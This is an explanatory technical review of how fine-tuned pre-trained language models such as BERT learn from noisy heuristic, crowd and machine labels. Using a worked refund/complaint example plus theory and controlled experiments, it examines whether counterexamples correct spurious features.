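# What pre-trained language models learn from noisy labels, and whether contradicting examples correct the bias

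## Fine-tuning on imperfect labels

A pre-trained language model is a neural network trained to predict text on a large corpus. Fine-tuning adapts it to a particular task, such as flagging abusive comments or assigning news articles to topics, by training it further on labelled examples. People often obtain the labels cheaply, from simple programs or paid non-expert workers, and such labels contain errors. Many of these errors are systematic, so a model can learn them along with the task.

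Pre-training needs no human labels because the correct answers are already in the text. Developers hide a word or cut a passage short, and the network assigns a probability to each word that could fill the gap or come next. Training then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual word more probable. Over a large corpus, the network learns to represent grammar, topic, tone and many factual associations. Google researchers published BERT, a model pre-trained this way, in 2018, and much of the research on label errors uses it.

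The usual fine-tuning procedure is short. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) added a small output layer to BERT and trained the whole network for at most four passes over the labelled texts; performance on held-out examples typically peaked within the first pass. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss −log p(ỹ | x), averaged over all examples, where p(ỹ | x) is the probability that the model gives to the training label ỹ for text x. The loss doesn't include the correct label y, so training pushes the model towards the wrong answer wherever ỹ and y differ.

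Large language models can now compete for the same work using only a prompt, without fine-tuning. Small fine-tuned models are still used mainly because they are cheap to run. Valdes Gonzalez found that BERT and related models matched and often beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard English classification tasks, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Stronger models have since replaced both, so the accuracy comparison may have changed, but the price per answer still matters to a company that classifies millions of messages a day.

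### Where cheap labels come from

Careful labelling is slow. In the social sciences, researchers must recruit coders, train them to understand the concept in the same way, and often have several people label each text (Castro-González, Chung and colleagues, 2024, *Cheap Learning*). Some tasks need specialists, and old labels may no longer fit when a system's purpose changes. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, gave these as reasons to have experts write labelling rules instead of labelling texts one by one.

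A labelling rule, also called a labelling function, is a simple program that assigns labels to texts. These labels are called heuristic labels or weak labels. Ratner and colleagues define a rule for a two-class task as a function from texts to −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means that the rule abstains. For example, one rule in *An Approach for Auto Generation of Labeling Functions for Software Engineering Chatbots* (2024) marks a query as "bug-related" if it contains the word "error". Castro-González and colleagues imagine a rule that files news articles under Australia if they mention Canberra and under the United States if they mention Boston, which would misfile an article about Boston in Lincolnshire. One rule in their experiments marks unusually long Wikipedia comments as personal attacks, because some abusive users repeat the same words until they reach the character limit.

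In the older practice of distant supervision, researchers labelled data with a single heuristic and assumed the labels were free of error, according to *Language Models in the Loop* (2022). Practitioners today usually write several rules and combine their outputs, either by majority vote or with a statistical model that estimates each rule's accuracy. Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues review many such models in *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022). Combining rules helps where they disagree, but if they all depend on the same vocabulary, they will tend to miss the same texts, and a vote cannot reveal the omission. The method is still being developed, and *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) lists noisy, redundant and conflicting rules among the method's main problems.

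Crowd labels come from paid non-experts, usually recruited through an online platform. Prices vary with the task and with how workers are vetted. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid $416 for judgements on 5,000 German TikTok comments, or about 8 cents a comment. The crowd study in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) cost 41 pence per example, with three workers labelling each one. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the nominal price was $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay every worker and could use only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33.

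Large language models have become another cheap source of labels. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label nearly 26,000 comments for $28, then fine-tuned four smaller models on these labels and, separately, on crowd labels. Three of the four models became better classifiers when trained on about 24,800 machine labels than on 3,800 crowd labels. Cheap labels can therefore be the sensible choice even for someone who can afford better ones, provided that their errors do little damage.

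### Random errors and errors that follow the text

The damage from label errors depends on how many there are and, often more, on their pattern. A worker who occasionally presses the wrong key makes random errors. For such errors, the probability of assigning a label ỹ can depend on the correct label y but not on the text x, which *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) writes as p(ỹ | y, x) = p(ỹ | y). In the simplest case, uniform noise with k possible labels and an error rate ε, the correct label is kept with probability 1 − ε, and each of the others replaces it with probability ε/(k − 1).

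A labelling rule breaks this condition completely. The text alone determines the label, so wording that the rule mislabels gets the same wrong label every time. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a rule that labels news texts "Africa" using a list of African countries and their capitals. The rule will never give that label to an article that names none of them, even if the article is about Africa.

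Human labelling errors can also depend on the text. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) gives the example of conversations full of the word "yeah", which may signal agreement or merely attention. An individual coder can easily lean towards one reading throughout. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers often write the second sentence themselves, and their habits of phrasing can then correlate with the labels.

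Machine labellers can introduce systematic errors of their own. Every variant of the labeller that Hakimi and colleagues tried marked comments about border control as hostile to immigrants far more often than the crowd did, by 45 to 63 percentage points, apparently because talk of borders tends to occur with negative language whatever the writer's stance. Too few comments were on this topic to affect the overall scores, so a model can score well on average and still be badly wrong on one subject.

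Random errors do less harm than systematic ones because nothing in the text predicts them. Most labels on similar texts are right, so a model that fits the majority doesn't learn the errors. Reidsma and Carletta simulated both kinds of error. They generated 3,000 artificial items, each with one feature and a true label, corrupted the labels, then trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000. With random errors, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because some of the answers counted as mistakes were correct. When they instead simulated an annotator who overuses one label, the network learned that bias at the higher error rates. The test labels had the same bias, so the network's measured score was too high.

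Results with a pre-trained model point the same way, but less clearly. When Zhu and colleagues replaced 70% of the labels in an English news dataset with random wrong ones, BERT's accuracy on correctly labelled test texts fell by only about 10%. On news in Hausa, a West African language, where labelling rules had got about half of the labels wrong, the drop reached 35%. Some of the gap may come from other differences, since the English set had 108,000 training examples and the Hausa set about 2,000, and Hausa required a multilingual version of BERT. The model's loss during training is more direct evidence about the cause. It stayed high on texts with random wrong labels, which made them stand out. With rule-made errors, the wrongly labelled texts were much harder to tell apart from the correctly labelled ones, so the model was fitting right and wrong labels at similar rates. The theory of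 systematic label errors gives reasons to expect this, and *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports that errors that depend on the text can lower accuracy even in small amounts.

### An invented example: complaints and refunds

Suppose a company has 1,000 customer messages and wants a model that recognises complaints. To save time, an employee writes one rule that labels every message containing the word "refund" as "complaint" and every other message as "not a complaint". Later, someone reads all the messages and records whether each one really is a complaint and whether its tone is angry or calm.

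| Contains "refund"? | Heuristic label | Correct label | Angry | Calm |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | Complaint | Complaint | 215 | 25 |
| Yes | Complaint | Not a complaint | 35 | 25 |
| No | Not a complaint | Complaint | 75 | 25 |
| No | Not a complaint | Not a complaint | 15 | 585 |

The heuristic labels are correct for 840 messages, made up of 240 complaints that mention a refund and 600 non-complaints that do not. The other 160 labels are wrong, and the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of message. The rule mislabels all 25 calm messages that mention a refund without complaining, such as "How long does a refund usually take?", while random errors at the same overall rate would mislabel about 4 of them.

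A model trained on these labels could learn any of three things. It could learn the labelling rule, which checks for the word "refund". It could learn the target concept, which is what the labels are meant to record, in this case whether the customer is complaining. Or it could learn a correlate, a property of the text that tends to occur with the labels in the training data but is neither the rule nor the target concept. The correlate here is an angry tone, since 250 of the 300 messages labelled "complaint" are angry and 610 of the other 700 are calm.

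| What the model learns | Agrees with the heuristic labels | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Labelling rule ("refund") | 100% | 84% |
| Target concept (complaint) | 84% | 100% |
| Correlate (angry tone) | 86% | 90% |

If the company tests its model on more messages labelled by the same rule, a model that copied the rule gets a perfect score, while one that learned the target concept scores lowest, below one that learned to detect angry tone. The company can detect this problem only by testing against correct labels. Reidsma and Carletta's simulation produced the same kind of inflated score.

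Average accuracy can mislead even when it is measured against correct labels. A model that has learned to detect angry tone misses all 50 calm complaints, such as a polite report of a missing parcel, and labels all 50 angry messages that are not complaints as complaints. It still classifies the other 900 of the 1,000 messages correctly, which is better than the rule that produced its training labels, so its average accuracy could be mistaken for evidence that it has learned what the company meant.

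*Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media* (Preoțiuc-Pietro, Găman and Aletras, 2019) supports the distinction between complaint and anger. It follows linguists in defining a complaint by a breach of the writer's favourable expectations. A tweet about a necklace that has not arrived after more than a week is a complaint, though it expresses no negative feeling towards the shop. The tweet "You suck" is negative but complains of nothing in particular. Classifiers that used only the output of existing sentiment and emotion models were right about at most 69% of the tweets, compared with 64% for always guessing the more common answer and about 80% for a classifier with the full set of word and style features. Tone was thus a much weaker guide in this data than in the invented table. The correct labels were also open to some dispute, since two experienced annotators agreed well but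 not perfectly (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance).

They also tried heuristic labels, collecting 18,218 tweets with one of seven hashtags, such as #badservice, and counting them all as complaints. They added an equal number of random tweets as non-complaints. Before training, they deleted the hashtags so that a model had to learn from the rest of the text. When they pooled these tweets with their hand-labelled ones, the classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 75.7, against 78.0 for the best classifier without them. A method that lets the same word count differently in the two sources raised it to 79.0. These classifiers had no pre-training, so the result shows only that the heuristic labels were usable when the method accounted for differences between the sources.

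### Contradicting examples and counterexamples

An obvious remedy is to train the model on some correctly labeled messages that it would otherwise misclassify. The choice of messages depends on what the model has learned.

A contradicting example is one whose correct label differs from the heuristic label. The table has 160 of these, consisting of 60 messages that mention a refund without complaining and 100 complaints that don't mention one. A counterexample is one whose correct label differs from the label a correlate points to. The table has 100 of these for angry tone, consisting of 50 calm complaints and 50 angry non-complaints.

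The "refund" rule and angry tone both give the wrong answer on 60 messages. Of these, 35 are angry, mention a refund and are not complaints, and 25 are calm complaints without the word. Angry tone gives the right answer on the other 100 of the 160 examples that contradict the rule. If the company corrects all 160 and trains the model on them alone, every example is evidence against the rule, but 100 are evidence for angry tone and only 60 are evidence against it. The model could stop relying on the word "refund" and rely on angry tone instead.

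The heuristic correctly labels 40 of the counterexamples: 25 calm complaints that mention a refund, and 15 angry messages that neither mention one nor complain. A search for mislabelled messages would therefore miss them. The company would first have to suspect that tone is the problem, and a real dataset would not have a column marking which messages are angry.

The table does not determine whether a model will learn the rule, the target concept or a correlate. On 860 of the 1,000 messages, the word "refund" and the tone point to the same label, so both explain those labels equally well. Which one the model learns then depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer one explanation of the training data over others that fit equally well. Pre-training may already have shaped that tendency. Which of the three does a pre-trained model learn? If it learns the wrong one, can more examples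 change that, whether they are in the training data from the start or added afterwards?

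## What theory predicts when label errors follow a rule

With two classes, random errors do not change which answer is more probable, so a model with enough data can learn the right answers from labels that are often wrong. This is not guaranteed when the errors follow a rule.

### Why random errors cancel out

Let y be 1 for a complaint and 0 for any other message, and suppose that a careless worker records the wrong label with probability r, whatever the message says. The recorded label ỹ is 1 in two cases: the message is a complaint and the worker got it right, or it is not a complaint and the worker got it wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

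P(ỹ = 1 | x) = (1 − r) P(y = 1 | x) + r (1 − P(y = 1 | x)) = (1 − 2r) P(y = 1 | x) + r.

If P(y = 1 | x) is exactly one half, so is P(ỹ = 1 | x). When r is below one half, 1 − 2r is positive and the two probabilities increase together, so they lie on the same side of one half. With r = 0.2, a message with a 90% chance of being a complaint has a 74% chance of the label "complaint", and one with a 30% chance has a 38% chance. A model that learns these label probabilities and picks the more probable label therefore gives the same answers as a model trained on correct labels.

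Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that this still holds when the error rate varies from text to text, so difficult messages can have more errors than easy ones. For every text, the rate must be below one half and the same for both classes. The result also assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the best classifier. With limited data, noise makes learning harder because it shrinks the differences that the model has to detect. In their bound, a model's excess error on correct labels is at most 1/(1 − 2r) times its excess error on the noisy ones, where r is now the highest error rate on any text. That factor is about 1.7 at an error rate of 20% and 5 at 40%.

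The guarantee also covers only a cut-off of one half. Suppose the company wants to review every message with more than a 20% chance of being a complaint. With r = 0.2, a message with a 10% chance is labelled "complaint" 26% of the time, so it would be reviewed by mistake. The correct cut-off for the noisy labels is 32%, but the company can calculate this only if it knows the error rate. When the two classes have different error rates, even the cut-off of one half has to change. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) lists many methods that correct for this.

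### Why a rule's errors do not

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a rule's error rate on any particular text is either 0 or 1. The rate is 1 on the 160 messages that the "refund" rule mislabels, and the argument above fails there. P(ỹ = 1 | x) is 1 for every message that contains "refund" and 0 for every other message, whatever the customer meant. The best predictor of the rule's labels is therefore the rule itself, and more messages labelled the same way only strengthen the evidence for it.

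Im and Grigas prove a related limit for label errors that depend on both the text and the correct label. Even with unlimited examples, no method can guarantee an excess error below a constant proportional to the average rate of label errors, unless it has some correct labels or makes strong assumptions about the data. The refund table helps explain why. Its heuristic labels would be the same if every message that mentioned a refund really were a complaint and no other message were, so no method could tell from those labels alone that the rule is wrong.

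Models trained on a rule's labels are often more accurate than the rule. To be so, a model must disagree with the rule mostly where the rule is wrong. Suppose a model can represent whether a message is a complaint but not which words it contains. The rule labels 240 of the 340 complaints "complaint" (71%) and 60 of the other 660 messages (9%). For this model, the rule's errors are effectively random. The majority label is right in both groups, so the model learns the target concept perfectly. A model that could represent only tone would learn to detect anger, because the rule labels 74% of angry messages and 8% of calm ones "complaint". A model that always answered "not a complaint" would also disagree with the rule, but it would be right only 66% of the time, compared with 84% for the rule.

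The choice of model matters in the same way in an example from Lang and colleagues, where a rule labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative. A classifier that uses only word counts can reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words. A simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pre-trained model that represents whole sentences, outperforms the rule on the reviews the rule covers and does reasonably well on the rest.

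Their explanation uses neighbouring texts, such as paraphrases. The "refund" rule mislabels "How long does a refund usually take?" as a complaint but correctly labels "When will I get my money back?" Suppose a model usually gives paraphrases the same answer. If it copies the rule's error on the first question, it will probably call the second a complaint too, which adds to its training loss. When wrongly labelled texts have enough correctly labelled neighbours, copying the errors raises the total training loss, and the model that best fits the heuristic labels is more accurate than the rule.

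Lang and colleagues call the property behind this argument expansion. For two sets of texts A and B, any subset U that makes up more than a share q of B must have neighbours N(U) that make up a large enough share of A:

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B).

Expansion between texts with right, wrong and missing heuristic labels implies limits on the model's error. The model only has to treat most neighbours alike on average. Expansion can be checked on a finite dataset, and limited experiments give some evidence that it holds in practice.

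Pre-training affects which texts count as neighbours. If a model represents messages mainly by tone, the 25 calm complaints that never mention a refund are neighbours of 585 calm messages that are not complaints. All 610 have the same heuristic label, so the training loss does not push the model towards the right answer for the 25. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a more favourable case, in which a student (the model in training) learns easy features from its teacher (the source of its labels) and relies on its broader pre-training for hard features that the teacher cannot capture.

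*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) ties the size of the improvement to the misfit, the extent to which the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels. That result applies to predicting numbers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to classification under conditions on the set of models that training can reach. Disagreeing with the teacher doesn't guarantee improvement, though. The model that always answers "not a complaint" disagrees with 30% of the heuristic labels and is worse than the rule.

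More data may not help either. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a student trained on labels from a teacher that had itself learned from a small labelled set. In both the teacher's and the student's data, a minority of examples break a familiar pattern, such as a photograph of a cow in a desert. If the minority's share is the same in both sets, the student always beats the teacher once it has enough of the teacher's labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows. The proof concerns a simplified regression model in which both networks can represent the right answer, so the setting is optimistic for a keyword rule.

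### What several rules can add

Data programming gets more out of heuristic labels by combining several rules. In the simplest version, Ratner and colleagues assume that rule i labels a text with probability βᵢ, that its label is then correct with probability αᵢ, and that the rules err independently of one another once the true label is fixed. Under these assumptions it is possible to estimate each rule's accuracy without a single correct label, because accurate rules agree with each other more often. Two rules that both label a text agree with probability

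αᵢαⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ).

If three rules have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the first and second would agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. Those three figures are enough to recover the accuracies if every rule is better than chance. Ratner and colleagues instead fit all the accuracies at once by finding the values that make the observed labels most probable. They then train a classifier on the resulting label probabilities, so that less certain labels count for less.

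"Data Programming: Creating Large Training Sets, Quickly" proves that the classifier's expected loss falls with the number of unlabelled texts at the same rate as it falls with the number of hand-labelled texts in ordinary training. The proof assumes that the training procedure generalises well, that the statistical model of the rules is correct, and that the true label is independent of the text's features once the rules' outputs are known. The simplest version also assumes that every rule is 80% to 90% accurate.

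*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that builds on this method but relaxes the assumption of independent errors. To show why this is needed, the paper gives an example in which five rules always give the same answer and are right half of the time, while five independent rules are right 99% of the time. Because the first five always agree, a model that assumes independence estimates their accuracy at 100% and that of the good rules at 50%. Snorkel therefore looks for correlations in the rules' outputs and accounts for them. However, *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) found that modelling dependencies that do not exist can cause substantial errors, even when the assumed structure looks sensible.

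The condition that the text adds nothing to the rules' outputs is harder to defend. Lang and colleagues object that if it were true, training a classifier would be pointless, because the rules would already capture everything the text reveals about the label. The condition is false in the refund table, where 14% of all messages without the word "refund" are complaints, but 83% of the angry messages without it are. A classifier can improve on the rule only because the text contains this kind of information, and the proof assumes that it doesn't.

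Both methods still did well in practice. On three tasks of extracting facts from text, data programming raised the F1 score by an average of 2.34 points over the older practice of taking the label from the first rule that applied. Models trained with Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. In one medical text, none of the 33 rules labelled a link between magnesium and a muscle disease, yet the trained network correctly identified it. Estimating the rules' accuracies contributed only part of this success. In five applications, it made the training labels 0.1 to 7 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote did, and Lang and colleagues cite later comparisons in which most such methods did not clearly beat majority vote once the final classifier had been trained.

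These methods don't help the company with one rule, because there is no second rule to compare it with. They also don't help when every rule fails on the same cases.

### Which correlations are spurious

Researchers call features like angry tone spurious, meaning that a model should not rely on them. They disagree about what makes a feature spurious, and the answer affects which examples would correct the model.

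Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should be informative about the label on its own, because its effect depends on context. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They therefore count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. They accept that a system built only to classify reviews accurately can make good use of "amazing", but they want to measure whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

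They also model how such correlations arise. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but whoever collects the data rejects a negative review containing it with probability d and draws another. The share of positive reviews among those with the word is then 1/(2 − d), or two thirds when d is one half. Collecting more data in the same way leaves that share unchanged and makes the correlation easier to detect. One remedy is to edit existing texts slightly and label them again. If the edits rarely touch the word, about half of them should change the label. Too few label changes leave some of the correlation in place, and too many reverse it in the edited texts.

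Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with a toy grammar that produces sentences such as "The pizza was not too greasy". If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change the sentiment of the sentence. This correlation is worth removing because it would not hold among reviewers with other tastes. Conversely, if exactly half of the positive and half of the negative sentences contain a negation, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one can reverse the label. Such balance is very unlikely in real text, so almost every word will correlate with some label. Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone cannot identify the harmful correlations, and that someone has to know which changes to a text should not change its label.

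*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) defines two measures of how a feature relates to a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so it is irrelevant to the label. The word "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs it to judge the sentence but cannot judge by it alone.

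By these measures, an angry tone is irrelevant to whether a message is a complaint, if that depends only on what went wrong. But the word "not" is necessary for "My refund has not arrived" to be a complaint. A model should ignore the tone but must learn how "not" combines with the words around it.

What balanced training data can achieve depends on whether the feature is irrelevant or necessary. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on NLI data in which the feature under study no longer predicted the label. They trained it on examples with the feature and tested it on examples without it, and vice versa. When the feature was an irrelevant "!!" at the end of a sentence, the model performed about equally well on both groups. When it was a high overlap in wording between the two sentences, which they class as necessary, models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly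 on low-overlap ones. Their explanation is that knowing synonyms is often enough when the wording is similar, while other pairs may require different knowledge, for instance that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels of high-overlap pairs does not supply that knowledge.

### How much evidence a counterexample provides

Anger should be the easier kind of feature to correct, but the company still has to choose the right messages. Angry tone predicts the correct label for 100 of the 160 contradicting examples. Those 100 are evidence for tone over the "refund" rule, but they don't favour the target concept over tone, because both predict the correct label. Only the other 60, or three in eight, do. The choice could easily be worse than random, because if the employee looks for missed complaints and notices the 75 angry ones first, every correction will fit the theory that angry messages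 are complaints.

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how many counterexamples might be needed. Suppose the odds are initially 10 to 1 that the labels follow angry tone rather than the target concept. These odds could reflect both the earlier training labels and a pre-trained model that represents tone more accessibly than complaints. The company then adds counterexamples whose labels are right 80% of the time. A label that agrees with the concept is four times as probable if the concept is the right explanation (0.8 against 0.2), so each such label divides the odds by 4.

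| Reliability of labels | Factor per counterexample | Odds for the correlate after successive counterexamples |
|---|---:|---|
| 80% | 4 | 10, 2.5, 0.63 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 10, 6.7, 4.4, 3.0, 2.0, 1.3, 0.88 |

If every label agrees with the concept, the odds fall below 1, and so reverse, after two counterexamples at 80% reliability and after six at 60%. But at 80% reliability, one label in five will disagree with the concept and multiply the odds by 4, and at 60%, two in five will disagree and multiply them by 1.5. With these labels included, it takes about 3 counterexamples on average to cancel the initial odds at 80% reliability and about 28 at 60%. If the company draws at random from the 160 contradicting messages, of which only three in eight are counterexamples, the averages rise to about 7 and 76 messages.

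These numbers are only an illustration, because gradient training is not Bayesian updating. A network adjusts its weights in small steps, usually over several passes through the same examples, rather than keeping odds for competing explanations. It may memorise a few counterexamples, or fit them no better than it fits label errors, without changing its predictions for other messages. The order of the examples can also matter. Order doesn't affect Bayesian odds, because the factors are multiplied together, but a network may end up with different weights depending on whether the counterexamples were in its training data from the start or came later.

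## Controlled experiments on which feature a model picks

The Bayesian example assumed initial odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the correlate. Experiments can measure which feature a real model favours and how many counterexamples it takes to change its answer. Researchers build training data in which two features always occur together, so that both predict every label. They fine-tune a model on these data, then test it on texts that have one feature without the other. Because both features fit the training labels equally well, the model's answers on the test texts reveal its inductive bias.

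### Grammar against surface patterns

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 such tasks, which they call MSGS (the Mixed Signals Generalization Set). Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. Surface features depend only on particular words, their positions, sentence length or capital letters. Linguistic features require some grammar. One task pairs the form of the main verb with the presence of the word "the":

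| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
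| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |

The sentences are strange because a program generates them from templates. All four contain an "-ing" verb, so a model has to identify which verb is the main one. The test sentences come from different templates, so a model can't succeed by recognising a familiar sentence frame.

A model's score is the correlation between its answers and the linguistic feature on the test sentences. The score is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it follows neither. A model that follows the linguistic feature on 90% of the sentences in each class scores 0.8.

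A low score would mean little if the model could not detect the linguistic feature. Warstadt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on every feature separately and discarded results for features it failed to learn. Most models learned most features almost perfectly. The main exceptions were two of the grammatical features, which models pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly.

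They compared 13 versions of RoBERTa. They pre-trained 12 themselves, three on each of four amounts of text, and the thirteenth was the developers' own RoBERTa-base. In some runs they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples labelled according to the grammar.

| Words of pre-training text | Counterexamples per 10,000 sentences before grammar overtook the surface feature |
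|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even with 100 |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Change already under way with none |

Models learned to detect grammatical features long before they began to favour them. Even RoBERTa-base, the only model to favour grammatical features with any consistency when there were no counterexamples, followed the surface feature much of the time. Most models favoured the grammatical features once counterexamples made up one per cent of the data, though a single counterexample would rule out the surface feature if the labels were known to be free of errors. Ten counterexamples among 10,000 sentences contribute little to the average training loss.

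The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more text, because the researchers considered smaller networks for the smaller corpora to avoid overfitting, and RoBERTa-base's training text also included news and web pages. The models' preferences also depended on the surface feature. Most models preferred grammar to sentence length without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred title case (capitalising each word) to grammar. When the alternative was title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples per 10,000 sentences to learn to detect irregular past-tense verbs, while the models pre-trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

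A preference for linguistic features also doesn't guarantee that a model picks the correct feature. The test labels in MSGS follow the grammar because the researchers chose to score the models that way. For picking out headlines, title case would be the better feature, and a bias towards grammar would hinder the model. In the refund example, such a bias might steer a model away from the keyword, but it wouldn't determine whether the model learns to detect complaints or anger, since both depend on more than single words.

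MSGS labels are also much cleaner than those of a labelling rule. Before the researchers add counterexamples, both features fit every training label, so even a weak bias can decide between them. In the refund example, only the rule fits every heuristic label. The target concept doesn't fit 160 of them, so a model needs a much stronger bias to learn it than to break a tie.

### How easily a model can extract each feature

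In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which feature a model would use, based on how easily it could extract each one. A model may learn to detect both whether a sentence contains "dog" and whether "dog" is the subject of "run", but the first is easier. Final accuracy doesn't show this difference if the model eventually learns to detect both reliably.

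They measured the effort by description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the labels for a set of texts that the person already has. The sender transmits the labels in blocks and spends one bit on each label in the first block. Both sides then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. If n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, the total is

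L = n₁ − Σ log₂ p(y | x),

where the sum covers all later labels and p(y | x) is the probability that the latest classifier gives to the correct label. A label with a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. An easy feature has a short description because the classifier becomes accurate after only a few blocks. Dividing the correlate's description length by that of the target feature gives the target's relative ease, which is above 1 when the target is the easier of the two.

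In the main experiments, models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the correlate was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" gives a counterexample, which is ungrammatical even though "lawyer" is still singular. Changing "lawyer" to "lawyers" as well gives a sentence with neither feature.

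For each pair, Lovering and colleagues started with 2,000 sentences that had both features or neither. They then varied the share of counterexamples between 0% and 50% of the data and recorded the lowest share at which the model's F1 score exceeded 0.99. The easier the target was relative to the correlate, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between the target's relative ease and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT. For two other pre-trained models, T5 and GPT-2, it was −0.67 and −0.50. When the target was clearly easier, models learned it without any counterexamples, even though the correlate fitted every training label.

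A simpler experiment, which trained a small network without pre-training on sequences of ten numbers, shows how large the effect can be. The correlate was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1, the description lengths were similar (a ratio of about 1.3), and 200 counterexamples in 200,000 sequences removed all errors. When the target was whether the first number equalled the last, the ratio was only 0.001. The network could learn to recognise matching first and last numbers in sequences that also contained a 2, but it kept relying on the 2 even when counterexamples made up a large part of the training data.

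This suggests another reading of the MSGS results. Warstadt and colleagues distinguish learning to detect a feature from learning that it matters. But their separate tests of each feature measured only final accuracy, and most scores were already close to the maximum. Grammatical features might have kept getting easier to extract as pre-training went on, which alone could explain why models came to favour them.

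The correlations don't prove that ease of extraction causes a model to choose a feature, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest testing this by training a model on another task that makes a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning it. Part of the correlation is also unsurprising, because in the grammar experiments they estimated the target's description length by training the same kind of model to make a distinction that the fine-tuned model later had to make, between counterexamples and sentences with both features. The measure requires such examples, so it is of little use to anyone who has not yet identified the correlate.

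### What pre-training contributes

If pre-training makes useful features easier to extract, networks that haven't been pre-trained should depend more on shortcuts. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found this in most of the 17 datasets they examined. The tasks involve labelling words or phrases, such as deciding whether "Google" names an organisation. Many phrases in the test data also appeared in the training data with only one label, so a classifier could memorise the label and ignore the rest of the sentence.

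Researchers trained small classifiers on representations from BERT and RoBERTa, and from copies of the same networks with random weights. They then removed every test item that memorisation could solve and measured the relative fall in accuracy. In a dataset for dividing sentences into phrases, memorisation could solve nearly 90% of the test items. Removing these cut the simpler classifier's accuracy by 12% with BERT and 25% with its random copy. Accuracy fell more with the random networks in 11 of the 17 datasets, and more than twice as much in 8 of those. In four of the other six, memorisation solved too few items for their removal to change the test much.

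A random network can give different words different representations, but these contain little useful information about the words' context. The classifier trained on them may have memorised labels because no better feature was available, so the experiment is weaker evidence about which feature a model picks when two are available. Ray Choudhury and Kalra also kept the networks' weights fixed and trained only the classifiers, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the whole network.

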